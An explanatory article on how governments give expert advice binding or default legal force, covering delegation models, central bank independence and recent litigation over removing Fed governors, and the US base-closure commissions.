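# Institutions that give expert advice binding or default force

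## How advice can be given legal force, and why governments do it

Governments take expert advice on most of what they do, and usually a politician hears the advice and then decides. Some laws give the advice more force by requiring a minister to answer it in writing, letting it take effect unless a legislature votes it down, or giving the decision to the expert body. Central banks that set interest rates are the best-known example. Other bodies have held comparable power over which military bases close, which medicines a health service pays for and which treatments insurers must cover.

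### Degrees of force

Advice has the least legal force when a leader need not request it and may ignore it. An American president, for example, can reject the advice of the Council of Economic Advisers, a small group of economists in the president's own executive office. A duty to consult requires a decision-maker to seek advice but not to follow it. Britain's Home Secretary must consult the Advisory Council on the Misuse of Drugs before moving a drug from one legal class to another, but may reject its advice. Under a comply-or-explain rule, the decision-maker must either follow the advice or publish reasons for departing from it. British ministers must publish their reasons if they set a national carbon budget at a different level from the one the Climate Change Committee recommended.

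A recommendation with default force takes effect unless a named authority acts to stop or replace it. Under the American base-closure law of 1990, once the president had approved a commission's list of bases and sent it to Congress, the list took effect unless Congress passed a resolution rejecting all of it. With binding force, the expert body's decision is itself the legal decision, and the political leader ordinarily cannot change it. The Bank of England's Monetary Policy Committee sets the interest rate this way, and the Treasury can give it orders only under a reserve power for extreme economic circumstances.

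An arrangement's label is a poor guide to how much power it transfers. A duty to give reasons can constrain a minister tightly if courts examine the reasons, and default force can be weak if a simple majority can quickly undo it. The amount of power transferred depends mostly on four features: who appoints the experts, who sets their criteria and inputs, what an override requires, and what the fallback outcome is.

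Appointments matter because they determine whose views the experts hold. Capture, meaning control of an expert body by those it was meant to constrain or regulate, usually happens through appointments, funding or control of information. The criteria and data the experts must use can matter as much as appointments. A panel that must apply a minister's formula to a ministry's figures may have very little discretion, even if its decision is binding.

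An override is the act by which a political authority sets the advice aside, together with the votes, time or reasons the act requires. Overriding advice is easy when a minister can do it by letter. It is harder when it takes a resolution that a president can veto, which in practice needs two-thirds of both houses of Congress. An all-or-nothing vote on a package that cannot be amended makes an override harder still, since a legislator who objects to one item must reject the whole package. The fallback outcome is what the law provides if nobody acts, for instance if the experts issue nothing or the legislature never votes. Under default force, a recommendation takes effect if the legislature does not act, whereas an ordinary bill would fail.

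### Reasons for binding oneself

Leaders ask for advice because experts know more than they do, but they need a further reason to give up the power to refuse it. One argument is that experts work harder when their conclusions will be followed, since an official who expects a study to be overruled has less reason to do it well.

Governments also give advice legal force to guard against their own temptation to break promises. Many policies work only if people believe they will last, but leaders can gain later by abandoning them, as when a government that promised low inflation wants a boom before an election. The same problem arises in regulating private investment. A government that wants a company to build a power station promises a fair price for the electricity, but once the station is built, the company cannot take it away and the government can win votes by cutting the price. A company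 that foresees this will not build. The promise becomes believable if the government lets a body that ministers cannot easily overrule set the price.

Governments also give advice legal force to avoid blame, a less respectable motive but probably just as common. Most legislators may agree that some military bases should close, while none will vote to close the one in their own district. If an outside body's list takes effect without a vote on each base, legislators can get the closures and still criticize them publicly.

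These motives call for different designs. If a government only lacks knowledge, good advice and an attentive minister might be enough. If it wants to back a promise, any override must be hard to use when the leader most wants to use it. A politician who delegates to avoid blame needs only visible distance from the decision, and has no special interest in whether the experts are right.

### Formal and real authority

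One person can have the right to make a decision while another effectively controls it. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) calls the right formal authority and the effective control real authority, and models how this separation arises. A leader and an expert (principal and agent, in economists' terms) choose among at least three projects that initially look identical. Some would do serious harm, so anyone who has learned nothing about them prefers doing nothing to picking blindly. Both put effort into learning the facts, and the leader succeeds with probability E and the expert with probability e. The expert's favourite project gives the leader, on average, a fraction α of the value B that she would get from her own favourite, so α measures how closely their interests agree.

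If the leader keeps the right to decide, she takes her own favourite when she knows the facts. When only the expert knows them, she approves his proposal without being able to judge it, because it is worth αB to her on average and a blind choice could be ruinous. Her expected gain, leaving aside the effort of learning the facts, is EB + (1 − E)eαB. If she gives the right away, the expert takes his favourite whenever he knows enough to choose, and her expected gain is eαB + (1 − e)EB. The difference is Ee(1 − α)B, so handing over the decision leaves her worse off only when both of them know the facts and their interests diverge.

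Suppose a minister has a 20 per cent chance of mastering a file, an expert has an 80 per cent chance, and α is 0.7. Although the minister has the formal right to decide, the expert's proposal goes through in 64 per cent of cases and her own choice in 20 per cent. Nothing is done in the rest. Her expected benefit is 0.648B. Giving the expert the right to decide lowers it to 0.600B if nobody's effort changes, but Aghion and Tirole show that the expert's effort rises because nobody can now overrule what he finds. If his chance of success rose to 90 per cent and hers stayed the same, her expected benefit would be 0.650B, slightly more than before.

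Ordinary political conditions raise an expert's real authority without any change in the law. Leaders who are overloaded or short of time approve more proposals without examining them. In a version of the model where the leader can investigate only after the proposal arrives, a shorter deadline leads to a more cursory check. Intervention is also harder when several superiors must agree to it, and Aghion and Tirole include the chambers of Congress among their examples of divided authority. An advisory body that reports to a busy minister just before a deadline can therefore have more influence than its legal powers imply.

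A leader who knows nothing can still make use of formal authority. If the expert can produce evidence that she is able to check, she can refuse to approve anything until he has ruled out the harmful options. Requiring experts to give reasons has roughly the same effect. She can also hand over the decision but keep a burdensome way of taking it back. Aghion and Tirole call this contingent delegation and give the impeachment of a president as one example. If reversing the expert is worse for her than a small mistake but better than a large one, she will reverse only the large mistakes. Giving advice default force works in much the same way when the advice is hard to override.

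All of this is theory, and Aghion and Tirole concede that real authority is hard to measure. Counting how often leaders overrule their experts, the obvious method, can mislead because experts do not make proposals they know will fail. Politicians may never overrule a body because they trust it, because they pay it little attention, or because it has a good sense of what they will accept.

### When to hand over a decision

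In that model the leader could find things out for herself. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) studies the harder case in which she can learn only from an expert who wants something slightly different. *Noisy talk* (Blume, Board and Kawamura, 2007) sets out the standard worked version in full. The right policy is equally likely to be any point between 0 and 1, and only the expert knows which. The leader's loss is the square of the distance between the policy chosen and the right one. The expert would like a policy higher than the right one by a fixed amount b, the expert's bias, which both of them know.

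The losses from two of her options are easy to calculate. If she decides without information, she picks the middle, 0.5, and her average loss is the variance of the uniform distribution, 1/12, or about 0.083. If she delegates, the expert always chooses a policy that is too high by b, so her loss is b².

The remaining option is for the leader to listen and then decide, but the expert's bias then makes his advice vague. Let b be 0.1 and the right policy 0.5. If the leader took reports at face value, the expert would report 0.6. Knowing this, she would subtract 0.1, and he, knowing that, would report 0.7, and so on, so she cannot trust any precise figure. She can trust a coarse statement, because overstating would then move the policy a long way. With b at 0.1, the expert can credibly say "low", meaning below 0.3, or "high", meaning above it, and the leader chooses the middle of the range, 0.15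 or 0.65. An expert who sees exactly 0.3 would like 0.4, which is halfway between those two policies, so he is indifferent. An expert who sees less prefers to say "low" and one who sees more prefers to say "high", so the leader can believe either word even though there is no penalty for lying. The "low" range is narrower, so "low" tells her more than "high" does. Outside the model too, an adviser who always wants more conveys more information when he asks for little.

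Crawford and Sobel proved that every equilibrium has this form, with the expert revealing only which interval the truth lies in. (Kono and Kandori (2021), in *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982) “Strategic Information Transmission”*, found incorrect statements in the proof that such equilibria exist and repaired it; the theorem stands.) The same indifference condition at each boundary makes every interval longer than the one below it by 4b. For N intervals to fit between 0 and 1, the added lengths, which sum to 2N(N − 1)b, must come to less than 1. The largest whole number that satisfies this is the number of messages the expert can credibly distinguish. An interval of length L contributes L³/12 to the leader's average loss, and adding up the intervals gives

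1/(12N²) + b²(N² − 1)/3.

The first term is the loss from having only N messages, and the second is the extra loss because the bias makes the intervals uneven. For a range of biases the figures are:

| Adviser's bias b | Credible messages N | Loss if the leader takes advice and decides | Loss if she delegates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7 | 0.003 | 0.0001 |
| 0.05 | 3 | 0.016 | 0.003 |
| 0.10 | 2 | 0.031 | 0.010 |
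| 0.20 | 2 | 0.061 | 0.040 |
| 0.27 | 1 | 0.083 | 0.073 |
| 0.30 | 1 | 0.083 | 0.090 |

At a bias of 0.1, the leader loses about three times as much by keeping the decision as by giving it to the expert. At 0.3 she should keep it, even though she can't believe anything he tells her and has to decide without his information. The row for 0.27 is unusual because the expert's advice is worthless, yet she still does better by letting him decide. This is true for biases from 0.25 to about 0.289 (the square root of 1/12). The expert still has his knowledge, and he withholds it only because she can react to what he says.

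*Authority and Communication in Organizations* (Dessein, 2002) makes the general case for delegation on these lines. Foerster and Habermacher describe its trade-off as one between the information lost when a biased agent only advises and the control lost when he decides, with the leader better off keeping control only when their objectives differ considerably. Dessein also found that keeping a veto usually leaves the leader worse off unless the conflict of interest is extreme. This is a problem for default force, which always leaves someone a kind of veto. An expert who fears a veto has to consider what will survive as well as what he thinks best, so some of the guessing returns. Contingent delegation suggests a partial solution, which is to make overrides so difficult that the expert seldom considers them.

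### How far the result holds

The advantage of delegation depends on details that vary between institutions. In Dessein's model, the expert already knows the answer. Deimen and Szalay (2017) show that advice can work better than delegation when the expert must choose what to learn. An expert with the power to decide learns what serves himself, whereas one who has to persuade may do better to learn things equally useful to both sides. *Informational control and organizational design* also reverses Dessein's result for a leader who can limit how precise the expert's information is. Control over an expert body's information can evidently be as valuable as control over its decisions.

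The effect of legal force also depends on the kind of question. A policy that can fall anywhere between 0 and 1 resembles an interest rate, but much expert work answers a yes-or-no question, such as whether to fund a drug or admit a product. *Accept or Reject* finds that when an uninformed leader faces an accept-or-reject decision, delegating it leads to the same outcome as the informative equilibrium of advice. If that carries over to government, legal force would change little in such cases for a leader who has no information of her own, and the reasons for granting it would have to come from promises or blame.

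Other work strengthens the case for delegation. The losses in the table assume that the leader and the expert communicate as informatively as their interests permit, but they may not. *Optimally Biased Expertise* (2022) points out that there is always another equilibrium in which the expert learns nothing and recommends at random, the leader ignores him, and neither can do better by changing course alone. In that paper's setting, delegation has only one outcome. People also seem to value control for its own sake. Dessein and Holden (2021) cite experiments in which subjects gave up expected earnings to retain it, so leaders may delegate too little even where delegation would reduce their expected losses.

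A larger gap is that the model includes only the leader and the expert. Voters can remove a minister whose decisions they dislike, but they usually can't remove the members of a panel. The term b² doesn't include this loss of accountability, which a politician escaping blame may count as a gain.

The model also assumes that the question has a right answer and that the expert can see it. Experts can estimate how many months of life a drug adds, but people who agree on every fact still disagree about what a month of life is worth to a health service. When goals are in dispute, the expert's bias has no single value, because an expert whose goals are close to this government's may have goals far from the next one's. Yet a government that makes advice binding to guarantee a promise needs it to stay binding under later governments.

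Finally, the leader in the model knows the adviser's bias, b. A minister who cannot tell whether the bias is 0.1 or 0.3 does not know whether handing over the decision would cut her losses by two-thirds or leave her worse off than guessing. She is roughly in that position with any adviser, including an AI system, whose aims nobody has managed to measure.

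## Independent central banks

A central bank issues a country's money and sets its short-term interest rate. When it raises the rate, borrowing costs more, households and firms spend less, and prices rise more slowly. In Britain, France and several other rich democracies, finance ministers set this rate until the 1990s, with the central bank as their adviser. They have since handed the decision to central banks, whose judgment is now binding. The main argument for the change was that governments could not make believable promises about inflation, though central bankers also know more about it than ministers do.

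### Why a promise of low inflation fails

Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott described the general problem in *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977). One of their examples is a flood plain. The government wants nobody to build there, so it announces that it will not pay for dams. But people know that once enough houses stand on the plain, the government will want to protect them, so they build anyway and the government pays for the dams.

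Robert Barro and David Gordon worked out the case of inflation in *Rules, Discretion and Reputation in a Model of Monetary Policy* (1983). Employers and workers agree wages in advance, allowing for the inflation they expect. If prices then rise faster than that, labour becomes cheap relative to what firms sell, so firms hire more people and output rises. Inflation that everyone foresaw has no such effect. Write π for inflation and πᵉ for the inflation the public expects, both in per cent, and suppose that the government tries to minimise

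½π² − 4(π − πᵉ).

The first term is the harm from inflation. The second, which the government subtracts, is the gain from surprising people. When the government acts, wages and expected inflation, πᵉ, are already fixed. A little more inflation then adds to the harm at a rate of π and to the gain at a rate of 4, so the government raises inflation until π reaches 4, whatever the public expected.

| Inflation the public expects | Inflation the government chooses | Government's loss |
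|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 4 | −8 |
| 4 | 4 | 8 |
| 4 | 0 | 16 |

If the public believes a promise of zero inflation, the government can keep it, for a loss of 0, or break it and enjoy a boom, for a loss of −8, so it does better by breaking it. The public foresees this and builds 4 per cent inflation into wages. Delivering zero inflation would now make real wages too high and put people out of work, for a loss of 16, so the government delivers 4 per cent, for a loss of 8. Output is no higher than with stable prices. Better advice would not help, because the government in the model already knows everything it needs to.

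A government that cares about its reputation can do somewhat better. Suppose that after a broken promise the public expects 4 per cent inflation for a year before trusting the government again. Breaking a promise of zero inflation then brings a gain of 8 now and a loss of 8 next year, so any government that gives next year less weight than this year will break it. Such a government can keep a looser promise. If q is the weight it gives next year relative to this year, the lowest inflation it can credibly promise is 4(1 − q)/(1 + q). That is about 0.2 per cent when q is 0.9, but 1.3 per cent when q is 0.5, as it might be for a government with an even chance of losing the next election. Officials with long terms can credibly promise lower inflation because they have more reason to give weight to next year.

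In *The Optimal Degree of Commitment to an Intermediate Monetary Target* (1985), Kenneth Rogoff instead proposed appointing a central banker who dislikes inflation more than the public does. A banker who dislikes it twice as much minimises π² − 4(π − πᵉ) and chooses 2 per cent, which cuts the public's loss from 8 to 2. One who dislikes it four times as much chooses 1 per cent, which cuts the loss to 0.5. A leader here gains by choosing an expert whose aims differ from her own, whereas an expert's bias harms her when she only needs information.

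Rogoff recommended a central banker with a strong but not unlimited dislike of inflation. A jump in oil prices raises inflation and lowers output, and a banker who cared only about inflation would respond by deepening the recession. Susanne Lohmann's *Optimal Commitment in Monetary Policy* (1992) added an override that the government can use only at some loss to itself. In her model, the banker responds to a very large shock by giving way to the government just enough to avoid being overridden, so the override affects policy even though it is never used.

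Bennett McCallum objected in 1995 that delegation only moves the problem, because a government tempted to break its promise on inflation will also be tempted to overrule or dismiss the central banker. He is surely right that a statute cannot remove the temptation. But a statute can make giving in slower and more conspicuous for the government than if it set interest rates itself, and the value of independence depends on how much slower.

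Alan Blinder, a former vice-chairman of the Federal Reserve, doubted that central bankers are tempted to push output above what the economy can sustain, and argued in *Central Banking in Theory and Practice* (1998) that they don't try to. If he is right, a country needs central bankers who are protected from politicians facing an election, but they don't have to be unusually averse to inflation.

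### Who sets the goal

Guy Debelle and Stanley Fischer (1994) distinguished goal independence, the freedom to decide what monetary policy should achieve, from instrument independence, the freedom to set interest rates to pursue a goal someone else has chosen. The Bank of England has only instrument independence. A 1998 Act requires the Treasury to state at least once a year what it means by price stability, and since 2003 the Treasury has defined it as 2 per cent inflation. The Bank's nine-member Monetary Policy Committee then sets the interest rate by vote.

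If inflation strays more than one percentage point from the target, the governor must write an open letter to the Chancellor of the Exchequer, the finance minister. The letter must explain why inflation missed the target, what the committee is doing about it and how long inflation will take to return to the target. This resembles a comply-or-explain rule in reverse, since the expert must explain to the politician. The Chancellor can criticize the explanation but can't use it as grounds for changing the interest rate.

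To direct the Bank of England on monetary policy, the Treasury would have to consult the governor and then use its reserve power for extreme economic circumstances. A minister who wanted a boom before an election would therefore have to declare an emergency in public. An order lapses after 28 days unless both Houses of Parliament approve it, and after three months even if they do. No government has used the power.

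America's Federal Reserve has more freedom than the Bank of England. Congress gave it the goals of maximum employment, stable prices and moderate long-term interest rates, but did not rank them or set numerical targets. In 2012 the Federal Open Market Committee, in which the seven governors vote with five presidents of regional reserve banks, chose its own inflation target of 2 per cent. The committee also decides how much unemployment to risk in order to bring inflation down faster, a decision that in Britain depends partly on the Treasury's instructions.

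### Whether independence lowers inflation

The best-known evidence comes from *Central Bank Independence and Macroeconomic Performance* (1993), by Alberto Alesina and Lawrence Summers. They scored the central banks of 16 rich countries on legal and institutional independence and compared the scores with economic results from 1955 to 1988. Germany and Switzerland had the highest scores and average inflation of about 3 per cent. Spain and New Zealand, near the bottom, averaged 8.5 and 7.6 per cent. Growth and unemployment showed no clear relation to independence, so low inflation did not seem to cause a lasting loss of output.

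Sixteen averages cannot show whether central bank independence causes low inflation. Germans who remembered the hyperinflation of 1923 might have insisted on an independent bank, but they might also have insisted on stable prices without one. Adam Posen argued in the 1990s that independence and low inflation both result from a financial sector strong enough to oppose inflation. When Marta Campillo and Jeffrey Miron (1997) compared a wider group of countries and allowed for differences such as openness to trade and past inflation, independence no longer explained much of the variation in inflation.

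Statutes are also a poor measure of how independent a central bank is in practice. Alex Cukierman, Steven Webb and Bilin Neyapti (1992) coded the laws of 72 countries and found that legal independence was associated with lower inflation in rich countries but not in developing ones. In developing countries, inflation was more closely related to how often central bank governors lost their jobs.

More recent indices cover far more countries and years. Ana Carolina Garriga and Cesar Rodriguez (2020) studied 118 developing countries from 1980 to 2013 and found lower inflation where the law gave the central bank more independence, especially in democracies. Davide Romelli (2022) dated reforms in 154 countries from 1972 to 2017, which lets researchers compare a country with its own past and so rule out lasting national attitudes as the explanation. But governments tend to reform the central bank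 when they have already resolved to bring inflation down, which weakens even this comparison. New Zealand's inflation, for example, had fallen by more than half from its 1987 peak before its central bank reform took effect.

Financial markets provide a sharper test because investors react to a reform at once. Refet Gürkaynak, Andrew Levin and Eric Swanson (2010) used British bond prices to infer the inflation that investors expected many years ahead. Ordinary economic news moved those expectations before the Bank of England gained independence in 1997, but not afterwards. The finding concerns one country, but it bears directly on whether people believed the promise of low inflation.

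Thomas Drechsel (2024) used presidents' daily records to compile their personal contacts with Fed officials. Richard Nixon had 160, and he pressed the Fed chairman, Arthur Burns, for lower interest rates before the 1972 election. Drechsel estimates that such political pressure raised prices persistently and did little for output, much as Barro and Gordon's model predicts, but his estimate depends heavily on the Nixon episode.

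President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan of Turkey gained sole power to appoint the central bank's governor in 2018 and dismissed three governors between July 2019 and March 2021. He dismissed the third two days after the bank raised its interest rate to 19 per cent. From September to December 2021 the bank cut the rate to 14 per cent, although inflation was already close to 20 per cent. The lira lost over 40 per cent of its value against the dollar that year, and official inflation reached 85 per cent in October 2022. After the 2023 election Erdoğan appointed new officials, who raised the rate from 8.5 to 50 per cent by March 2024. Inflation was below 45 per cent by the end of 2024.

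Energy prices explain part of the rise in Turkey's inflation in 2022, but inflation had already reached 36 per cent before Russia invaded Ukraine. Erdoğan also publicly argued that high interest rates cause inflation. His interest rate cuts may owe as much to this mistaken theory as to the temptation in the model, and an independent bank would have given some protection against both.

### The democratic objection and the policy-rule bills

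Interest rates affect who finds work and who can afford a house, and voters cannot remove the central bankers who set them. Milton Friedman, who wanted low inflation himself, argued in 1962 that a democracy should not give so much power to a body outside direct political control. Defenders of independence usually reply that elected politicians still choose the goal and the experts choose only the means. Paul Tucker, a former deputy governor of the Bank of England, argues in *Unelected Power* (2018) that independence is legitimate only if legislators set a clear objective that the public can monitor and keep large choices about distribution for themselves.

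The reply works better for Britain than for the United States, where the Fed chose its own inflation target. It is also hard to reconcile with Rogoff's remedy, which works only because the banker's goals differ from the public's. The means are not neutral either. Since 2008 central banks have bought government bonds on a huge scale to lower long-term interest rates, which raises the price of assets owned mostly by richer people.

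Friedman's own answer was a rule fixed in law. Republicans in the House of Representatives took up a milder version in bills of 2014, 2015 and 2017. The House passed the later two, the FORM Act and the Financial CHOICE Act, but the Senate passed none of them. Within 48 hours of each meeting, the Open Market Committee would have had to send Congress a formula showing how its interest rate would respond to named economic measures. Congress's auditors would have checked it. The committee would also have had to explain any difference between its formula and a reference rule written into the bill, which John Taylor had devised in 1993:

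interest rate = inflation + ½(output gap) + ½(inflation − 2) + 2.

The output gap is the percentage by which output exceeds what the economy can sustain. With inflation at 3 per cent and output 1 per cent below the sustainable level, the rule gives an interest rate of 5 per cent. The Fed could have chosen another formula and departed from it when conditions changed, as long as it gave its reasons, so the formula would in effect have had comply-or-explain force.

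Taylor supported the legislation. He argued that policy had worked best in the 1980s and 1990s, when it was close to his rule, and that unusually low rates after 2003 had fueled the housing boom. He also argued that a published formula would give Congress something specific to question the Fed about. Janet Yellen, then the Fed's chair, told Congress in 2014 that committing to a mathematical rule would be "a grave mistake". After the financial crisis, Taylor's formula had produced a rate below zero, which the Fed could not readily set. Opponents also feared that an audit after every meeting would give legislators a regular occasion to press for lower rates.

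Another difficulty is that the formula depends on an estimate of the output gap, which nobody can observe directly. An error of two percentage points in that estimate moves the prescribed rate by one point. Athanasios Orphanides (2003) showed that with the estimates available in the 1970s, Taylor's rule would have recommended roughly the policy that produced that decade's inflation. A central bank that makes its own estimate of the gap also has considerable control over what the rule prescribes.

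In 2017 the Fed began comparing its policy with several standard rules in its regular reports to Congress. It left the comparison out in February 2022, when the rules implied rates far above its own, and restored it that June. A legal requirement to include the comparison would have prevented the omission. It might not have led the Fed to raise rates sooner, since the Fed believed it had good reasons for waiting and could have stated them.

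### Whether a president can dismiss the experts

A president who can dismiss central bankers at will has little need to change their legal powers. On 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court decided two cases about protections against dismissal and reached opposite results.

The first began in March 2025, when President Trump dismissed the two Democratic members of the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces competition and consumer law. By statute he could remove them only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance, and he alleged none of these. In *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that the restriction was unconstitutional and overruled *Humphrey's Executor*, the 1935 precedent that had supported independent agencies. The majority reasoned that the Constitution vests executive power in the president, so the officers who exercise it must answer to him, and he must answer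 to the people. The majority also doubted that independence produces government by experts, since officials free of the president often become more subservient to Congress.

The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026) describes the Fed as the only exception, for now, to a general rule that presidents may remove senior executive officers at will. Fed governors serve 14-year terms, and the president may remove them only "for cause". In August 2025 the director of the Federal Housing Finance Agency accused Governor Lisa Cook of claiming two homes as her principal residence on mortgage documents in 2021, before she joined the Fed. Trump demanded her resignation within half an hour of the accusation appearing online and declared her dismissed five days later. Cook denies the accusation.

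In *Trump v. Cook* (2026), the Supreme Court refused, by five votes to four, to let Cook's dismissal take effect while her lawsuit continues. The immediate procedural ground was that she was entitled to an explanation of the evidence, a way to respond and a deadline for doing so. The majority also held that courts can review a president's claim to have cause, and that the cause must be substantial. It observed that if any past misstep could serve as a pretext, a governor would have it in mind when voting.

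The majority distinguished the Fed from other agencies mainly by its history. Congress chartered the First Bank of the United States in 1791 and the Second in 1816, and left most of the control of both with private shareholders. The majority presented the Fed as their successor, and quoted Alexander Hamilton's fear that the mere suspicion of political control would ruin a bank's credit, an eighteenth-century version of the commitment problem.

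Critics found the historical account weak. Good Authority's *SCOTUS stays Cook slaughter* points out that the two early banks were profit-seeking companies with no responsibility for monetary policy, and Brookings' *Fed independence after Trump v. Cook* predicts that historians will find the account superficial. Justice Barrett, who voted with the majority in *Slaughter*, saw a "serious tension" between the two rulings.

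Whether independence rests on economic or historical grounds matters for other expert bodies, including the health panels whose recommendations bind insurers. A regulator that guarantees investors a fair price for electricity has much the same economic case for independence as a central bank, but it has no predecessor dating to 1791. The boundary is uncertain even for financial regulators. Notice & Comment, a blog on administrative law, explains that the ruling does not clearly separate monetary policy from the Fed's other work, and dismissed members of the credit union regulator are now citing their agency's resemblance to the Fed.

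The justices left the meaning of "cause" largely open. They rejected both the government's view that any concern about a governor's integrity is enough and Cook's view that only a few specific failings count. They did not decide whether she had done anything wrong. Axios' *The Fed's independence is still on the line* (2026) warned the next day that a president might still remove governors on a pretext if he followed a more careful procedure. Congress could settle the matter by defining "cause", or abolish the protection by ordinary legislation.

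That autumn Trump tried again to remove Cook. On 7 October he set up a committee to investigate her and report to him on whether there was cause for removal, according to The Straits Times' *Trump renews bid to fire Fed's Cook with fresh White House inquiry*. Its members are his chief economic adviser, Kevin Hassett, and two other administration officials. They planned a closed hearing at the White House for 5 November and later moved it to 14 December, as Ballard Spahr's *Trump Committee To Hold Hearing On Possible Removal Of Lisa D. Cook* (2026) reports. On 17 November Cook's lawyers announced that she would not attend. In a letter quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Federal Reserve's Cook refuses to participate in White House hearing* (2026), they called the panel a façade for a decision already made. The committee has reserved the right to hold her absence against her. Her lawsuit is back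 before the district court.

The Fed has so far resisted President Trump's demands for lower rates. In September 2026 it raised them under Kevin Warsh, whom Trump had chosen as chairman that year, and Trump complained that Warsh should have voted against the rise. On 3 December Trump again called for a cut, days before a meeting at which the Fed looked likely to raise rates a second time, according to The Straits Times' *Trump says Fed chair Kevin Warsh called him* (2026). He also said Warsh had telephoned him that morning. The Fed's published calendars have omitted earlier calls between the two men, so outsiders cannot tell how much private pressure accompanies Trump's public demands.

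## Base closures and Medicare cuts: packages that take effect unless Congress stops them

Governments gave central banks binding power largely because they could not trust themselves to keep a promise about inflation. The United States Congress faced a different problem with military bases and Medicare, the federal health insurance programme for people aged 65 and over and some younger disabled people. Most members wanted to spend less on both, but nearly every specific cut had opponents who cared about it far more than anyone else did. Congress twice responded by having an outside body propose a package that would take effect unless Congress stopped it. Five base-closure commissions worked this way between 1988 and 2005. Congress created the Medicare board in 2010 and abolished it in 2018, and the board never had any members.

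### Why single closures failed

For most of American history, presidents opened and closed bases with little challenge. After the Pentagon shut many bases left over from the Second World War, Congress passed a law in 1977 that required the Pentagon to study any major closure at length, report the results and wait before going ahead. Opponents could challenge the study in court, often on environmental grounds. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Base Closure and Realignment (BRAC)*, the law effectively halted major closures.

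Members of Congress had good reasons to protect one another's bases. Suppose there are 100 districts, and closing a base saves $10 million a year, or $100,000 for each district, but costs its home district $5 million. An amendment to spare one base costs every other district only $100,000. Members who fear that their own base could be next will vote for the amendment and expect the same favour in return, and if everyone does this, nothing closes. Now suppose 30 closures are put in one package that can't be amended. Each district saves $3 million, so the 70 districts with no base on the list gain, while the other 30 each lose a net $2 million. The package passes easily, although each closure would have failed on its own.

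In 1988 Congress set up a commission to list military bases for closure, and Congress would have to accept or reject the list as a whole. The Secretary of Defense appointed the members. The closures went ahead, but the Congressional Research Service's *Military Base Closures* records complaints that party politics had influenced the choice of bases. A new law in 1990 therefore gave the appointments to the president and required the Senate to confirm them.

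### The procedure of 1990

The 1990 Act governed the base-closure rounds of 1991, 1993 and 1995 and, with amendments, the round of 2005. The Secretary of Defense first published the selection criteria for comment, and they became final unless Congress passed a law rejecting them. For 2005 Congress wrote the criteria itself, ranking military value above savings and the effect on local economies.

The secretary then used the criteria and a plan for the size of future forces to choose which bases to close or realign, and published the list. Realigning a base means moving some of its units or work elsewhere. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, reviewed the data and the method.

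The list next went to the commission, which had eight members in the first three of these rounds and nine in 2005. The commissioners held public hearings and visited bases. They could change the list only where they found that the secretary had deviated substantially from the criteria or the force plan. In 2005 a simple majority could remove a base from the list, but adding one took seven of the nine votes. The commission therefore worked more like an appeal court than a planning body, and the Pentagon still proposed most of the closures.

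The president had to accept or reject the commission's list as a whole. If he rejected it, he sent it back with his reasons, and the commission could revise it once. If he rejected the revised list too, the round ended with no closures.

Once the president approved a list, Congress had 45 days to enact a joint resolution rejecting all of it. Recesses of more than three days did not count toward the 45 (Congressional Research Service, 2005). The Act specified the resolution's text, limited the time for considering it and prohibited amendments (Congressional Research Service, 2015). The president could veto the resolution, and 34 senators were then enough to block an override and protect the list. If Congress did nothing, the Pentagon had to begin the closures within two years and finish them within six.

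### Why the order of moves mattered

Members of Congress voted for this procedure before they knew which bases would close. The president approved the list before they could act on it, so he would almost certainly veto a resolution against it. Schlossberg's *BRAC History* notes that members who defeated the whole package to save one base would also take the political blame.

Gilligan and Krehbiel (1987), in *Collective Decision-Making and Standing Committees*, give a further justification for banning amendments, which they worked out for ordinary legislation. In their model a committee can learn, with some effort, how a policy will turn out, while the full legislature cannot. If the legislature can amend the bill, the bill is only advice. A committee with different aims will keep that advice vague, as in Crawford and Sobel's model, and may not bother to learn much. If the legislature can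 only choose between the bill and existing law, the committee can tilt the bill somewhat towards its own aims and still get it passed. This gives the committee a reason to study the subject and write a bill that reflects what it found. As with delegation, the legislature is better off if the committee's aims are close enough to its own.

This probably helps explain why the Pentagon was willing to spend years preparing a round of closures, since nobody could amend its list on the floor of the House. But ignorance was not Congress's main problem with bases, and the 1990 Act went well beyond Gilligan and Krehbiel's rule. In their model, a bill that fails to win a majority leaves existing law in place, whereas a base-closure list needed no majority to take effect.

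### What the commissions closed and spared

Congress never stopped a base-closure list. It came closest in 2005, when the House voted 324 to 85 against disapproval. Tilghman (2025) reports in *Excess Military Infrastructure and the Base Realignment and Closure (BRAC) Process* that the five rounds designated 424 bases or parts of bases for closure or realignment, and that each round reduced the Pentagon's infrastructure by an average of 5 per cent, measured by replacement cost.

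The commissions did change the Pentagon's lists. The Pentagon tried to close Fort McClellan, an army base in Alabama, in 1991 and 1993, but no commission agreed until 1995. In 2005 the commission rejected 13 of the Pentagon's 190 proposals outright. It kept open a submarine base in Connecticut, a naval shipyard in Maine and Ellsworth Air Force Base in South Dakota. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that Eielson Air Force Base in Alaska kept its active aircraft unit. But the commission accepted 86 per cent of the proposals, some with amendments, so in practice the Pentagon held most of the authority because it wrote the first list.

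In 1995 the commission added to its closure list two large Air Force maintenance depots, in California and Texas, that the Pentagon wanted to keep. President Clinton could not remove them from the list, so he approved it but proposed that private contractors continue the work at the same sites. Republicans accused him of protecting jobs in two states that mattered to his re-election. In 1998 Congress rejected the Pentagon's request for two more rounds, and in 1999 it ignored another request (National Journal, 2017). Distrust over the depots was one reason. Congress did not authorize the next round until December 2001.

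### Costs and savings

According to Pentagon data that GAO reviewed, the first four rounds of base closures had saved an estimated net $28.9 billion by 2003 and would save about $7 billion a year after that. GAO considered the estimates imprecise because the armed services did not update them regularly.

For the 2005 round of closures, the Pentagon forecast net savings of nearly $50 billion over 20 years. GAO's *Military Bases* (2005) questioned the figure before the commission voted. The commission called it "vastly overestimated" because the Pentagon had counted as savings the pay of troops it would only move to other jobs. GAO's later audits showed that the commission's own forecast was also far too high.

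| The 2005 round | Commission's forecast | GAO's later figure |
|---|---|---|
| One-time cost | $21 billion | $35.1 billion |
| Construction (part of that cost) | $13.2 billion | $24.5 billion |
| Savings per year | $4.2 billion | $3.8 billion |
| Net value over 20 years | $36 billion | $9.9 billion |

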